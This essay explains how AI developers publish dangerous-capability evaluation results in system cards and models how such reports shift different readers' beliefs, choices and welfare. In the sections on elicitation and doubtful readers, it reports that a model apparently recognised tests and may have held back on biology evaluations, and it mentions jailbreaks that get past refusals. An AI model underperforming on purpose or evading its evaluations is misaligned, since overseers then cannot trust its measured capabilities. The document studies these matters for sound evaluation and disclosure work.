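# Publishing the results of dangerous-capability evaluations: how much to disclose, in what form, and how different readers respond

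## What evaluation reports disclose, and who reads them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into protected computer networks or making a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models run these tests before a release, often with help from outside laboratories and government institutes. Company policies, voluntary pledges and some official codes now call for the tests, and several leading developers regularly publish results. Published results are available to everyone at the same time, including hospitals choosing software, investors, rival companies, security teams, and people looking for a weapon.

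In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) distinguished what a model can do from what it tends to do, and used "alignment evaluation" only for tests of the latter. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and building further AI systems. By extreme harm they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their rule of thumb, which leaves safeguards out of the first measurement, was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it misbehaves.

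### From threat model to threshold

Testers start from a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, what skills and money they would have, and at which step an AI model would help them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses how much results can depend on the people and resources in the test. A model that doesn't help a trained virologist may still help a novice overcome an obstacle, so a finding about one assumed attacker does not transfer to another.

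The simplest tests are question sets. For the Virology Capabilities Test, PhD-level virologists wrote 322 scenario-based questions about practical laboratory know-how. In agentic tests, the model carries out a multi-step task, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. Uplift trials use a design from medicine. One group of people attempts a task with the model, a control group attempts it without, and the difference in their results counts as the model's contribution.

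Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, such as by rewriting prompts, giving the model tools, allowing more attempts or training it further. Scores are lower bounds on capability because better elicitation might raise them. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly raise its performance. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers did too little to elicit its abilities, and readers cannot tell which unless the report describes what the testers did.

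A newer difficulty is that models can recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than in GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from uneven biology results that the model was probably holding back, but noise or poor elicitation could produce much the same pattern.

A test usually produces a number, which means little without a range of uncertainty and something to compare it with. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the AAIMES Network, a group of government AI-testing bodies, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so a competitor with 87 right answers may be no better. Evaluators can compare a model with human experts or with an earlier model. In an OpenAI test that used recent flaws in the Chrome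 browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of the attacker's choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has committed to act differently, for instance by adding safeguards or holding the model back. OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has thresholds named High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines Critical in cybersecurity as the ability, given the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and build attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No single test score can establish that a model has reached this level. OpenAI first announced that Astra might reach it, and confirmed this only after more tests.

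Anthropic gives its verdict on biology and chemistry in prose. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it says the model has "CB-1" capability, which concerns known weapons, but not "CB-2" capability, which concerns novel ones. Its reason for withholding CB-2 is that the model still has several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in a predecessor. When Anthropic reached a similar verdict on its next model, thezvi asked in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The question is fair because, without an answer, readers learn which side of the threshold the model is on but not how close it came.

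### The system card

Developers gather these results in a system card, a document they publish with the model. OpenAI described its card for GPT-5.6 as "a detailed report of the work we did to understand and mitigate" the model's safety risks before deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, lists the tests behind the judgement in each area, and then describes safeguards and threat models.

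*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) draws on consultation with 23 experts to set out what the chemical and biological section of a model card should disclose so that readers can retrace the path from threat model to conclusion. Under its checklist, developers should state the threat model and which results would rule danger in or out. They should describe the test, including the number of questions, the grading method, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and how the model's capabilities were elicited. They should report the scores with their uncertainty and the number of runs, along with a human or other baseline. They should also state their conclusion and what evidence would overturn it. The checklist covers only the quality of the reporting, so a complete card can still describe a poor test.

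Leaving a small detail out of an evaluation report can mislead readers. For the system card of its o3 model, OpenAI changed a published multiple-choice benchmark into open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. Without a full account of the change, a reader who compared the new score with scores on the original would draw the wrong conclusion.

### Results before and after safeguards

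A "pre-mitigation" result comes from a version of the model that has no safety measures and refuses nothing. A "post-mitigation" result comes from a version with trained refusals, filters or both. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, argue that developers should report the two together.

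A developer that publishes only the post-mitigation result can make a capable model look harmless. The model scores low because it refuses, and readers don't learn what it could do if someone used prompts that get past its refusals (a jailbreak), retrained it through a fine-tuning service, or stole its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Publishing only the pre-mitigation result can also mislead. A high score alarms readers about a model whose public version may refuse nearly every dangerous request, and a low score can hide safeguards that do not work, which will matter once the next model is more capable.

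Bowen and colleagues tried the idea on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that almost never set off a refusal. To test the safeguards, they used 39 open-ended rewrites that a filter had classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half the dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied about as often as o1 but scored only 55% on knowledge, so neither measure alone distinguishes all three models.

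With 39 questions, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points either way, so the difference between GPT-4o and o1 is reliable but smaller differences are much less so. The verdicts also depend on where the limit is set. If 60% accuracy is too high, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, and if 80% is acceptable, all four models might be fit to deploy. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (FAR.AI, 2025) describes its own limits as arbitrary and meant only to illustrate the method.

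Bowen and colleagues argue that refusal rates are worth reporting even when a developer can show that a model cannot do the harmful thing, because they are evidence about safeguards on which later models will depend. This argument is stronger for a regulator planning ahead than for a customer deciding today. Bowen and colleagues also acknowledge that making a version that refuses nothing can itself create a security risk. At a minimum, they want developers to state publicly which thresholds a model crossed and to give government institutes the details that would be risky to publish.

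Models can have several layers of safeguards, so some tests fall between "before" and "after" safeguards. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model with its refusal training but without the production safeguards around it, and warned that the results measure only that one layer. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, so one capability result applies to two products with different risks.

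### What the publisher decides

The AAIMES Network recommends openness by default, except for datasets that contain hazardous knowledge, attack methods that testers discovered, and test questions that later models might train on. Shevlane and colleagues add that even a result published without further detail can be hazardous, and cite the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. A report's length is a poor guide to how much it discloses. Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, and thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, often found scores in the longer document that he had no way to interpret.

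A publisher can report the same finding as a score, a band, a pass/fail result or prose. GPT-6.2 Astra's 53.5% is a score, "Critical" is a band, and a statement that a model did or did not cross a particular line is a pass/fail result. A score lets readers apply their own limit, whereas with a band or a pass/fail result, the publisher has already applied its own. Prose can include the developer's reasons or very little information. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta's public account of its weapons-related tests on Llama 3.1 consisted of one sentence denying any "meaningful uplift" for malicious actors.

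Publishers also choose when to disclose results. OpenAI announced the Critical finding on 1 September 2026, two days before it released Astra with its card, and on 22 September it corrected health-test values in the card after finding a misconfiguration. A card describes a model at launch, but OpenAI also keeps a web page of results that it updates afterwards, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that publishers provide a timeline of which audiences received which results and explain how they handle evaluations they ran but never reported.

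A publisher can disclose different information to different readers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving governments the most information, including details of coming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would get only information about risks and safeguards, and a developer would have to contribute information to receive any.

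A developer that evaluates its own model has an obvious interest in the result, and outsiders sometimes disagree with it. OpenAI's biology tests pointed to little progress in GPT-6.2 Astra, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. As a compromise on sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body and print that body's statement in the card. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, pays for its own public tests of frontier models and keeps editorial control over the findings. It also runs private evaluations for AI developers, the kind of relationship the AAIMES Network wants evaluators to declare.

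### The audiences

An audience is a group of readers who act on a published result. Kolt and colleagues wrote for governments, developers and experts. They left out two other audiences, investors and customers, whose decisions can also change after they read a system card.

| Audience | What it decides | What it knows privately | What it stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Whether to use the model, and for what | Its own systems, staff and past incidents | A useful tool, or the cost of a breach |
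| The public | Whether to trust AI products and back new rules | Personal experience, little about the model | Safety, even for people who never use AI |
| Investors | Whether to fund the developer, and at what price | Their own forecasts, sometimes company accounts | Money, if a release slips or lawsuits follow |
| Rival developers | How fast to release, how much to spend on safety | Test results for their own models | Market position |
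| Defenders | What to repair first, which tools to adopt | Where their own systems are weak | Security, or access to a helpful model |
| Attackers | Whether a model is worth trying | Their own skills and targets | Time, money and secrecy |
| Regulators | Whether to inspect, restrict or wait | Confidential filings and intelligence | Lives and property, or the benefits of a model they block |

One organisation can appear in several rows. A bank may be a customer, an investor and a defender at once, and its interests in these roles can conflict. OpenAI tightened its default limits on riskier requests because of GPT-6.2's cyber results. According to Infobae, the company acknowledged that this restricts some legitimate research into software flaws and makes the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

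Comparing how a report affects such different readers requires three terms. Belief dispersion is how far apart readers' estimates of the same risk are, usually measured by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If one reader puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 10% and another at 30%, the mean is 20% and the variance is 0.01. Risk attitude is how much expected benefit a reader gives up to avoid uncertainty or a bad outcome. Welfare is the total of all audiences' gains and losses, including harm to people who never read the report. Welfare does not always rise with how much readers know. In the economic model in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025), wider sharing sometimes leaves readers with less information overall but makes every type of reader better off.

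In a hypothetical case, a developer has a model that is either safe or dangerous, where "dangerous" means that outsiders can turn it against the organisations that run it. Everyone initially puts the chance that it is dangerous at 20%. The developer's test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Two customers are deciding whether to use the model, and each would gain $1 million if it is safe and lose $1 million if it is dangerous. With a 20% chance of danger, each customer's expected gain from using it is $0.8 million − $0.2 million = $0.6 million.

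The tolerant customer weighs a dollar lost the same as a dollar gained, and uses the model whenever the chance of danger, *p*, is below 50%. The cautious customer weighs each dollar lost as heavily as nine gained, and uses the model only if 1 − *p* is greater than 9*p*, which means *p* is below 10%. Before any report appears, the tolerant customer uses the model and the cautious one declines, giving up $0.6 million of expected benefit to avoid the possible loss.

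Suppose also that each use of a dangerous model costs other people $2 million. The tolerant customer's use then adds to welfare only if 1 − *p* is greater than 3*p*, which means *p* must be below 25%. When *p* is between 25% and 50%, that customer still uses the model, even though the expected cost to other people exceeds the customer's expected gain.

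## How one public report changes the beliefs and choices of different readers

The two customers deciding about a model with a 20% chance of danger held the same belief and differed only in caution. Most real readers also differ in what they already know. A bank has records of attempts to break into its network, a rival developer has test results for a similar model, and neither shares them with the other. Economists represent this with a public signal that every reader sees, such as a system card, and a private signal for each reader. A more precise public signal normally brings readers' beliefs closer together, though their choices may still differ. It may not bring beliefs closer when readers disagree about how the test works, or when the result bears on several questions at once.

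### Readers who agree about the quality of the test

Suppose that the harm a model could do is a number on some scale. All readers start with the same prior belief about it, a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with precision *t*, so its variance is 1/*t*. The published result equals the true number plus a random error with precision *p*, which here is a precision and no longer a chance of danger. Each reader's private signal equals the true number plus a separate error with precision *q*, and all the errors are independent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives each reader a weighted average:

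estimate = (*t* × prior mean + *p* × published result + *q* × private signal) / (*t* + *p* + *q*)

Readers share everything in this formula except the private signal, which has a weight of *q*/(*t* + *p* + *q*). Private signals vary around the true number with a variance of 1/*q*. The variance of the estimates is that variance times the square of the weight:

dispersion = [*q*/(*t* + *p* + *q*)]² × 1/*q* = *q*/(*t* + *p* + *q*)²

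If *t* and *q* both equal 1, the dispersion is 1/4 without a report (*p* = 0) and 1/16 with a report whose precision is 2. Two readers whose private signals are 2 points apart have estimates 1 point apart before the report and half a point apart after it. The gap halves whether the result is alarming or reassuring, because the published number contributes the same amount to every reader's estimate.

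However, agreement is poor evidence of accuracy. *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment* (Barron, Kim and colleagues, 1998) applies this model to stock analysts who forecast a company's earnings. It splits a typical analyst's expected squared error into the dispersion and an error that all analysts share because they rely on the same public information. In the notation used here, the shared error equals (*t* + *p*)/(*t* + *p* + *q*)². Averaging many forecasts tends to cancel out private errors but not the shared error. In the illustration, the report reduces dispersion by three-quarters but the shared error by only one-quarter, from 0.25 to 0.1875.

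If readers have good private information, with *q* equal to 4, the same report even raises the shared error, from 0.04 to about 0.06. Each reader is better informed than before, but the average of their estimates is less accurate, because everyone has moved some weight from their own evidence to the same document. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the average, such as a regulator who polls experts.

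Readers may also stop collecting private information. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (Ui, 2022) models a policymaker who chooses how precise a public signal will be before readers decide how much to spend on learning more. Readers buy less private information when the public signal is more precise. The reduction is largest when each extra unit of private precision costs the same. If readers also have no reason to match each other's actions, one unit of public precision replaces exactly one unit of private precision. A hospital that would have paid for its own tests of a model might rely on the system card instead. It would save money but be no better informed, and it would share any mistake in the card with every other reader.

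The table gives illustrative values for these cases, with *t* equal to 1 and *p* rising from 0 to 2.

| Case | Dispersion | Shared error | Total error of one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private precision stays at 1 | 0.25 → 0.0625 | 0.25 → 0.1875 | 0.50 → 0.25 |
| Private precision stays at 4 | 0.16 → 0.08 | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| Readers cut private precision from 3 to 1 | 0.1875 → 0.0625 | 0.0625 → 0.1875 | 0.25 → 0.25 |

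In all three cases the readers agree on *p*. If they don't, a report can create disagreement where there was none. Suppose two readers with no private information both start with an estimate of 0 and a prior precision of 1, and the published result is 4. Both raise their estimates, but a reader who gives the test a precision of 3 moves to 3, while a reader who gives it a precision of one-third moves only to 1. Leaving the elicitation method out of a report makes this kind of disagreement more likely.

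### Readers who doubt the source

The same result can move readers' beliefs in opposite directions if they disagree about what could have produced it. In another example, three readers each think there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous before the developer publishes a "below threshold" result.

The trusting reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the test is reliable, meaning that every safe model and no dangerous model scores below the threshold. The other 10% is the chance that the test is unreliable and every model scores below the threshold. The doubtful reader considers the same two possibilities but thinks there is only a 20% chance that the test is reliable. The suspicious reader thinks that dangerous models recognise the test and hold back, so they always score below the threshold, while nervous testers flag 40% of safe models, so only 60% of safe models score below it.

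Each reader starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the model is dangerous. After seeing the result, the reader multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing this result from a dangerous model divided by the chance of seeing it from a safe one.

| Reader | Chance of result if dangerous | Chance of result if safe | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
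| Trusting | 10% | 100% | 0.1 | 9% |
| Doubtful | 80% | 100% | 0.8 | 44% |
| Suspicious | 100% | 60% | 1.67 | 62.5% |

The variance of the readers' beliefs rises from zero to about 0.05, even though each reader reasons correctly from their assumptions about the test.

The reassuring result also lowers both readers' trust in the test. An unreliable test gives this result every time, but a reliable one gives it only half the time here, so the trusting reader's confidence in the test falls from 90% to 82% and the doubtful reader's from 20% to 11%. An "above threshold" result would have made both readers certain that the model is dangerous, because they assume that only a reliable test can give that result, and only to a dangerous model. This means assuming that an unreliable test errs only towards reassurance, which seems reasonable if the tester is a developer with a product to sell, but less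 so if it is an outside group that gains attention from alarms.

Repeating the test doesn't change the doubtful reader's estimate. An unreliable test returns "below threshold" every time, and a reliable one does the same for a safe model, so the reader still puts the chance of danger at 44% after a hundred such results. A "below threshold" result from a second tester, whose reliability doesn't depend on the first's, can lower that estimate. It falls to 39% if the reader thinks the second tester has a 20% chance of being reliable, and to 7% if the reader puts that chance at 90%.

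*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) works out when people who reason correctly can respond to the same evidence in opposite ways. Suppose there are two possible hypotheses, such as "safe" and "dangerous". If people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, their beliefs must move in the same direction, however far apart they started. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions if another factor also affects the evidence and they disagree about that factor. For example, two spectators may agree that white is winning a chess game but disagree about which player is stronger, because they disagree about who is playing white. In the three readers' case, the other factor is the tester's honesty.

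Jern and colleagues applied this to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies with opposite findings. Each side became more convinced of its original view, which psychologists have usually attributed to bias. But a participant might believe that researchers tend to find what they expect, and that most researchers disagree with the participant. A study against the participant's view would then be unsurprising whether or not its finding was right, while a study in favour would be harder to attribute to the researchers' expectations and would deserve more weight. The reaction could therefore have been reasonable, though this doesn't show that the participants actually reasoned this way. Jern and colleagues did run their own experiment, in which people tended to move in the directions their theory predicts.

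### The limits of polarization

How far can evidence push people apart if they fully agree on how the test works? In *Political polarization*, Dixit and Weibull (2007) offered an explanation, consistent with Bayes' rule, for why some citizens want to reverse a failed government policy while others want more of it. Later work has used their strict definition of polarization, under which one person's whole range of beliefs shifts down and the other's shifts up. By that definition, a report polarizes a pessimist and an optimist about AI only if, for every level of harm, the pessimist's estimate of the chance of exceeding it rises or stays the same and the optimist's falls or stays the same.

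Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff proved in 2013 that a single public result cannot make readers' full probability distributions diverge if the possibilities form a finite list along one dimension and readers agree on how likely each result is under each possibility. They also pointed out that Dixit and Weibull's examples show a weaker effect, in which only people's average expectations diverge.

In a simple example of this weaker kind of divergence, harm can be 0, 1 or 2. An optimist gives these levels chances of 40%, 50% and 10%, and a pessimist gives them 10%, 50% and 40%. A report then rules out the middle level, perhaps by showing that a safeguard either works completely or fails completely. The optimist now gives an 80% chance to harm of 0 and 20% to harm of 2, so expected harm falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The pessimist's expected harm rises from 1.3 to 1.6. Someone who asked the two readers only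 for their expected harm would see that their averages had moved apart, but would miss that the optimist now thinks the worst outcome is twice as likely as before.

The impossibility result covers only one dimension, but *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) shows that beliefs about several questions can all polarize at once. Its example concerns economic and immigration policy, but the same numbers can illustrate a model that might be dangerous in cybersecurity, biology, both or neither. An optimist puts a 37.5% chance on neither, 12.5% on both, and 25% on each area alone. A pessimist puts 12.5% on neither, 37.5% on both, and the same 25% on each area alone. A report then shows that the model is dangerous in both areas or in neither, but gives no information about which.

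Both readers rule out the two mixed cases. The optimist is left with a 75% chance of neither danger and a 25% chance of both, so the chance of danger in each area falls from 37.5% to 25%. The pessimist's chance of danger in each area rises from 62.5% to 75%. Their estimates have moved further apart in both areas, even though they trust the report equally and understand it the same way. Something similar could happen if a system card gave good evidence that one underlying skill explains a model's results in several areas but poor evidence about how strong that skill is.

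Danenberg also identified which evidence can keep such beliefs apart even when it is repeated endlessly. If there are two questions with two possible answers each, the evidence must indicate that the answers match. If there are more possible answers, the evidence must leave the highest and lowest answers to each question possible but rule out some combinations of them. It also must not point clearly to high or low answers overall, or link high answers to one question with low answers to the other.

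However, the two readers move in the same direction on questions that combine the two dangers. Both double their estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous in both areas, the optimist from 12.5% to 25% and the pessimist from 37.5% to 75%. Both also lower their estimate of the chance that it is dangerous in at least one area, the optimist from 62.5% to 25% and the pessimist from 87.5% to 75%. The gap between them still widens from 25 to 50 percentage points on both questions. Danenberg proved that a single result can never polarize beliefs under a stricter standard that also compares combinations like these. A poll about each danger separately would show the readers moving in opposite directions, while a poll about "at least one danger" would show that both feel safer.

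### Different private knowledge about different questions

In the standard case, everyone's private signal concerns the same quantity. When the news concerns something different from people's private knowledge, it can push their opinions further apart. *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) gives the example of a large country deciding whether to help rebels against a foreign dictator. Citizens have different private opinions of the dictator, and the news is about the rebels. As people become surer what the rebels are like, those who think badly of the dictator become more certain that the rebels would be better, while those who think well of him become more certain that they would be worse.

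In one model, the right action depends on whether two unknown facts match, so a private signal about only one of them doesn't help a person choose. Suppose two people receive opposite private signals about the first fact, each from a source that is right 80% of the time. Both still give each action a 50% chance of being correct. After one public signal about the second fact, also right 80% of the time, one person gives a particular action a 68% chance of being correct and the other gives it 32%. With many more public signals about the second fact, these estimates approach 80% and 20%. Public signals about both facts would eventually remove the disagreement.

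Andreoni and Mylovanov then tested this in a laboratory. Near the end of each session, they showed participants what the others in their group had chosen, which was enough to work out the others' private signals and reach agreement. A sizeable minority still disagreed. On average, participants gave their own information more than twice the weight they gave the others'. Much of this difference came from people who had also made a basic error in the first round. Without them, the extra weight was about 50% and not statistically significant. Andreoni and Mylovanov found that participants did not discount the others' information when they saw it directly. If readers of system cards behave in the same way, publishing the evidence behind a safety judgement should settle more disagreements than showing that other companies have adopted the model.

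Investors often care about other people's opinions as well as the facts, because they plan to sell. *The more we know on the fundamental, the less we agree* (Kondor, 2011) uses this to explain why trading increases after public announcements, which might be expected to increase agreement and so reduce trade. In a version adapted to AI, a model's risk is the sum of two unrelated parts, its capability and the weakness of its safeguards. Early investors have private information about capability, and their future buyers have private information about safeguards.

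Suppose early investors know something about a model's capability and later buyers know something about its safeguards. Before any report, knowing about capability doesn't help an early investor guess what later buyers think, so all early investors make the same guess. A report then gives a noisy estimate of the total risk. An early investor who privately thinks capability is high concludes that the safeguards must be fairly good and that later buyers probably know this. One who thinks capability is low concludes the opposite. The report therefore makes early investors agree more about the risk but less about what later buyers will believe.

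This effect is small in Kondor's simple example. With every precision set to 1, the report reduces the dispersion of opinions about the risk itself from 0.25 to 0.04, and raises the dispersion of guesses about the later buyers' average opinion from zero to only 0.0016. Those guesses are furthest apart when the report's precision is two-thirds. They converge again as the report becomes very precise, because the later buyers then rely almost entirely on it. The effect is therefore likely to be strongest for reports of middling quality. It also requires the two groups' private information to have little in common.

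### From beliefs to choices

Customers and investors also decide how much to stake on a model, which economists call their exposure. It might be the number of tasks a company gives the model or the size of a shareholding. Suppose a reader values the expected net benefit from each unit of exposure, but subtracts a penalty for risk equal to half of the reader's risk aversion times the variance of the total gain. The variance per unit is 1/(*t* + *p* + *q*), and the variance of the total grows with the square of the exposure. The best choice is the point where one more unit adds as much to the penalty as to the expected benefit:

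exposure = expected net benefit × (*t* + *p* + *q*) / risk aversion

Kondor uses a formula of the same form for investors, whose expected net benefit is the expected value of the asset minus its price.

Suppose *t* and *q* again equal 1, and the expected net benefit is fixed at 1 for two readers. The tolerant reader's risk aversion is 1 and the cautious reader's is 2.

| | No report (*p* = 0) | Report (*p* = 2) |
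|---|---|---|
| Dispersion of beliefs caused by private signals | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Tolerant reader's exposure | 2 | 4 |
| Cautious reader's exposure | 1 | 2 |
| Gap between exposures | 1 | 2 |

The report brings the two readers' beliefs closer together but widens the gap between their exposures. Both increase their exposure because they are less uncertain, and the risk-tolerant reader increases it more. That reader's exposure is still exactly twice the cautious reader's, so the gap has grown in absolute terms but not in proportion. If the exposure is to a dangerous model, the absolute amount determines the damage.

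Holding the net benefit at 1 isolates the effect of precision, but a real report would also change the expected benefit. If bad news halved the expected benefit to 0.5, both exposures would return to their starting values of 2 and 1. If the benefit fell further, the gap between the exposures would be narrower than before the report.

When equally cautious readers have different private signals, a better report brings their estimates closer together but also makes each of them act more strongly on the remaining difference. In this formula the two effects cancel exactly. With a risk aversion of 1 and private signals 2 points apart, the report narrows the gap between the readers' estimates from 1 point to half a point, but their exposures differ by 2 both before and after it. This assumes that the price of using the model stays fixed, which is more realistic for a customer with a subscription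 than for an investor in a stock market.

The result is different when people try to match their action to the level of risk, as a security team might when it sets its budget in proportion to the danger it expects. Ui found that, for such choices, more precise public information keeps people's actions closer to the average but makes the average vary more, because everyone responds to the same signal. Better reports should therefore make defenders' budgets more alike, but a mistake in a report would make them all too high or all too low.

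A report can lead customers who disagreed about whether to use a model to make the same choice, even if their beliefs were always identical and their attitudes to risk don't change. The two customers who started with a 20% chance of danger disagreed because the cautious one accepts a chance of at most 10%, while the tolerant one accepts up to 50%. If the developer's test raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 5% and both use the model. If the test raises an alarm, the chance rises to 67% and neither does.

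The reverse can happen with the trusting and doubtful readers, whose estimates of the risk fell from 50% to 9% and 44% respectively. Although their estimates are 35 percentage points apart, both will use the model if they accept any risk below 50%. If they both require a risk below 10%, only the trusting reader will use it.

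## When more public information raises or lowers welfare

In the simplest case, a reader gets a report free, understands the test behind it, and makes a choice that nobody else reacts to. They can't expect to lose from having the report, because they could always ignore it. A result named after the statistician David Blackwell extends this to comparisons between reports. One report is more informative than another if someone who has it could reproduce the other by adding noise unrelated to the truth. They could then make any decision they would have made with the noisier report, so they do at least as well with the more informative one.

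If the tolerant customer who initially put the chance of danger at 20% uses the model only when it passes the developer's test, the expected gain rises from $0.6 million to $0.68 million. There is a 72% chance that the model is safe and passes, and a 4% chance that it is dangerous and passes.

Blackwell's result covers only the person who decides. Suppose instead that the chance of danger starts at 60%, so the tolerant customer declines, and that a report will move it to 40% or 80% with equal probability. At 40% the customer uses the model and expects to gain $0.2 million, but other people expect to lose $0.8 million, because each use of a dangerous model costs them $2 million. On average across the two reports, the customer gains $0.1 million, other people lose $0.4 million, and welfare falls by $0.3 million. Lukyanov and Zolotarev (2026), in *Hidden Eligibility and the Credibility of Adoption*,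 draw the same distinction for a product that benefits outsiders, where better information never lowers a user's own expected payoff but can lower total welfare.

Readers can also make each other worse off, even when nobody outside the group is affected.

### Matching other readers

Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which people win by picking the faces that most other entrants will pick. Morris and Shin (2002) turned this into a model in *Social Value of Public Information*. Each reader chooses a number, such as a price for shares in an AI developer, and has a loss with two parts. The first part, with weight 1 − *r*, grows as the reader's choice gets further from the true value. The second, with weight *r*, depends on how much further the reader is from other readers' choices than the average reader is. One reader's gain on the second part is another's loss, so it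 cancels out in the total, and welfare depends only on how close the choices are to the truth.

Let *a* be the precision of the public report and *b* the precision of each reader's private signal (*p* and *q* in the earlier formulas), and suppose readers know nothing else. Each reader's best choice is then

choice = [*a* × published result + (1 − *r*)*b* × private signal] / [*a* + (1 − *r*)*b*]

A reader who wanted only to be accurate would give the private signal its full weight, *b*. The wish to match others shrinks that weight by a factor of 1 − *r*. The expected squared distance from the truth is

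loss = [*a* + *b*(1 − *r*)²] / [*a* + *b*(1 − *r*)]²

If *r* is 0.75 and *b* is 16, the loss is 0.0625 without a report. A report with a precision of 2 raises the loss to 0.083, and the loss returns to 0.0625 only when the report's precision reaches 8. The weak report raises the loss because readers give it a weight of one-third, when one-ninth would make their estimates most accurate. If they used one-ninth, the loss would fall to 0.056.

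Rational readers can overreact in this way. Suppose the weak report gives a value of 0 and one reader's private signal is 9. That reader's best estimate is 8. But the other readers have also seen the 0, so the reader expects their average estimate to be about 7.1, and expects them to think the average is about 6.3. Each further round of guessing moves closer to the published number, because it is the only one everybody shares. The reader ends up choosing 6.

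A small increase in the report's precision is harmful only if *r* is above one-half and *a* is below *b*(2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*). Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, pointed out that this range is narrow. The product (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*) is never more than one-eighth, so the increase can do harm only if the variance of the report's error is more than eight times that of a single reader's private signal. Svensson thought this extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on economic data than any one firm does. He also showed that a report at least as precise as each reader's private signal always leaves welfare higher than no report would.

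In a reply with the same title, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted both conclusions. They noted that when *r* is close to 1, a report must be almost as precise as private information to be better than publishing nothing. They also gave an example in which the report and the private signals share an error, as they might if both reflect flawed conventional wisdom. A central bank has two sources, one of which contains the shared error. It can publish its best estimate from both sources or publish only the independent one. With *r* at 0.5 and the two sources equally noisy, the combined estimate has half the error variance of the independent source, but publishing it gives a loss of 0.389, compared with 0.347 for the independent source alone. This result is sensitive to the numbers. Svensson preferred a case in which the shared error affects the bank's source half as strongly, which makes the combined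 estimate the better choice, with a loss of 0.2.

A similar problem could arise with AI evaluations if the developer and its customers have relied on the same faulty benchmark. The developer's best overall estimate would then contain the same error as the customers' own estimates, and a result from a new kind of test might serve them better even if it is noisier.

The bigger assumption in Morris and Shin's model is that matching other people has no value to society. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, generalised the analysis to a wide class of economies in which people's actions affect one another. The effect of public information on welfare depends on how strongly people try to align their actions compared with how strongly they should for the good of the group. Suppose each reader loses by being far from the average choice, so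 everyone gains when choices move closer together. Readers behave exactly as before, but now they use the report efficiently. With the same values of *r* and *b*, the total loss falls from 0.0625 without a report to 0.042 with a report of precision 2 and 0.021 with one of precision 8.

Investors who plan to resell their shares come closest to the harmful version, because much of what one trader gains by guessing what others think is another trader's loss. But most of these investors know little about a model beyond what its developer publishes, so Svensson's objection has some force for them. Customers may want to use the same model as their suppliers, but they fit the harmless version because compatibility saves everyone money. A security team that sets its budget to suit its own network has little reason to match what others spend, so *r* is near zero, the loss is 1/(*a* + *b*), and any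 improvement in the report helps.

### Giving up private research

When a better report leads readers to do less research of their own, they save money but decide less accurately than if they had kept it up. To weigh these two effects, Ui writes welfare as a combination of the dispersion of people's actions around the average action, the volatility of that average, and the cost of private research. A better report lowers dispersion and raises volatility, as with defenders' budgets.

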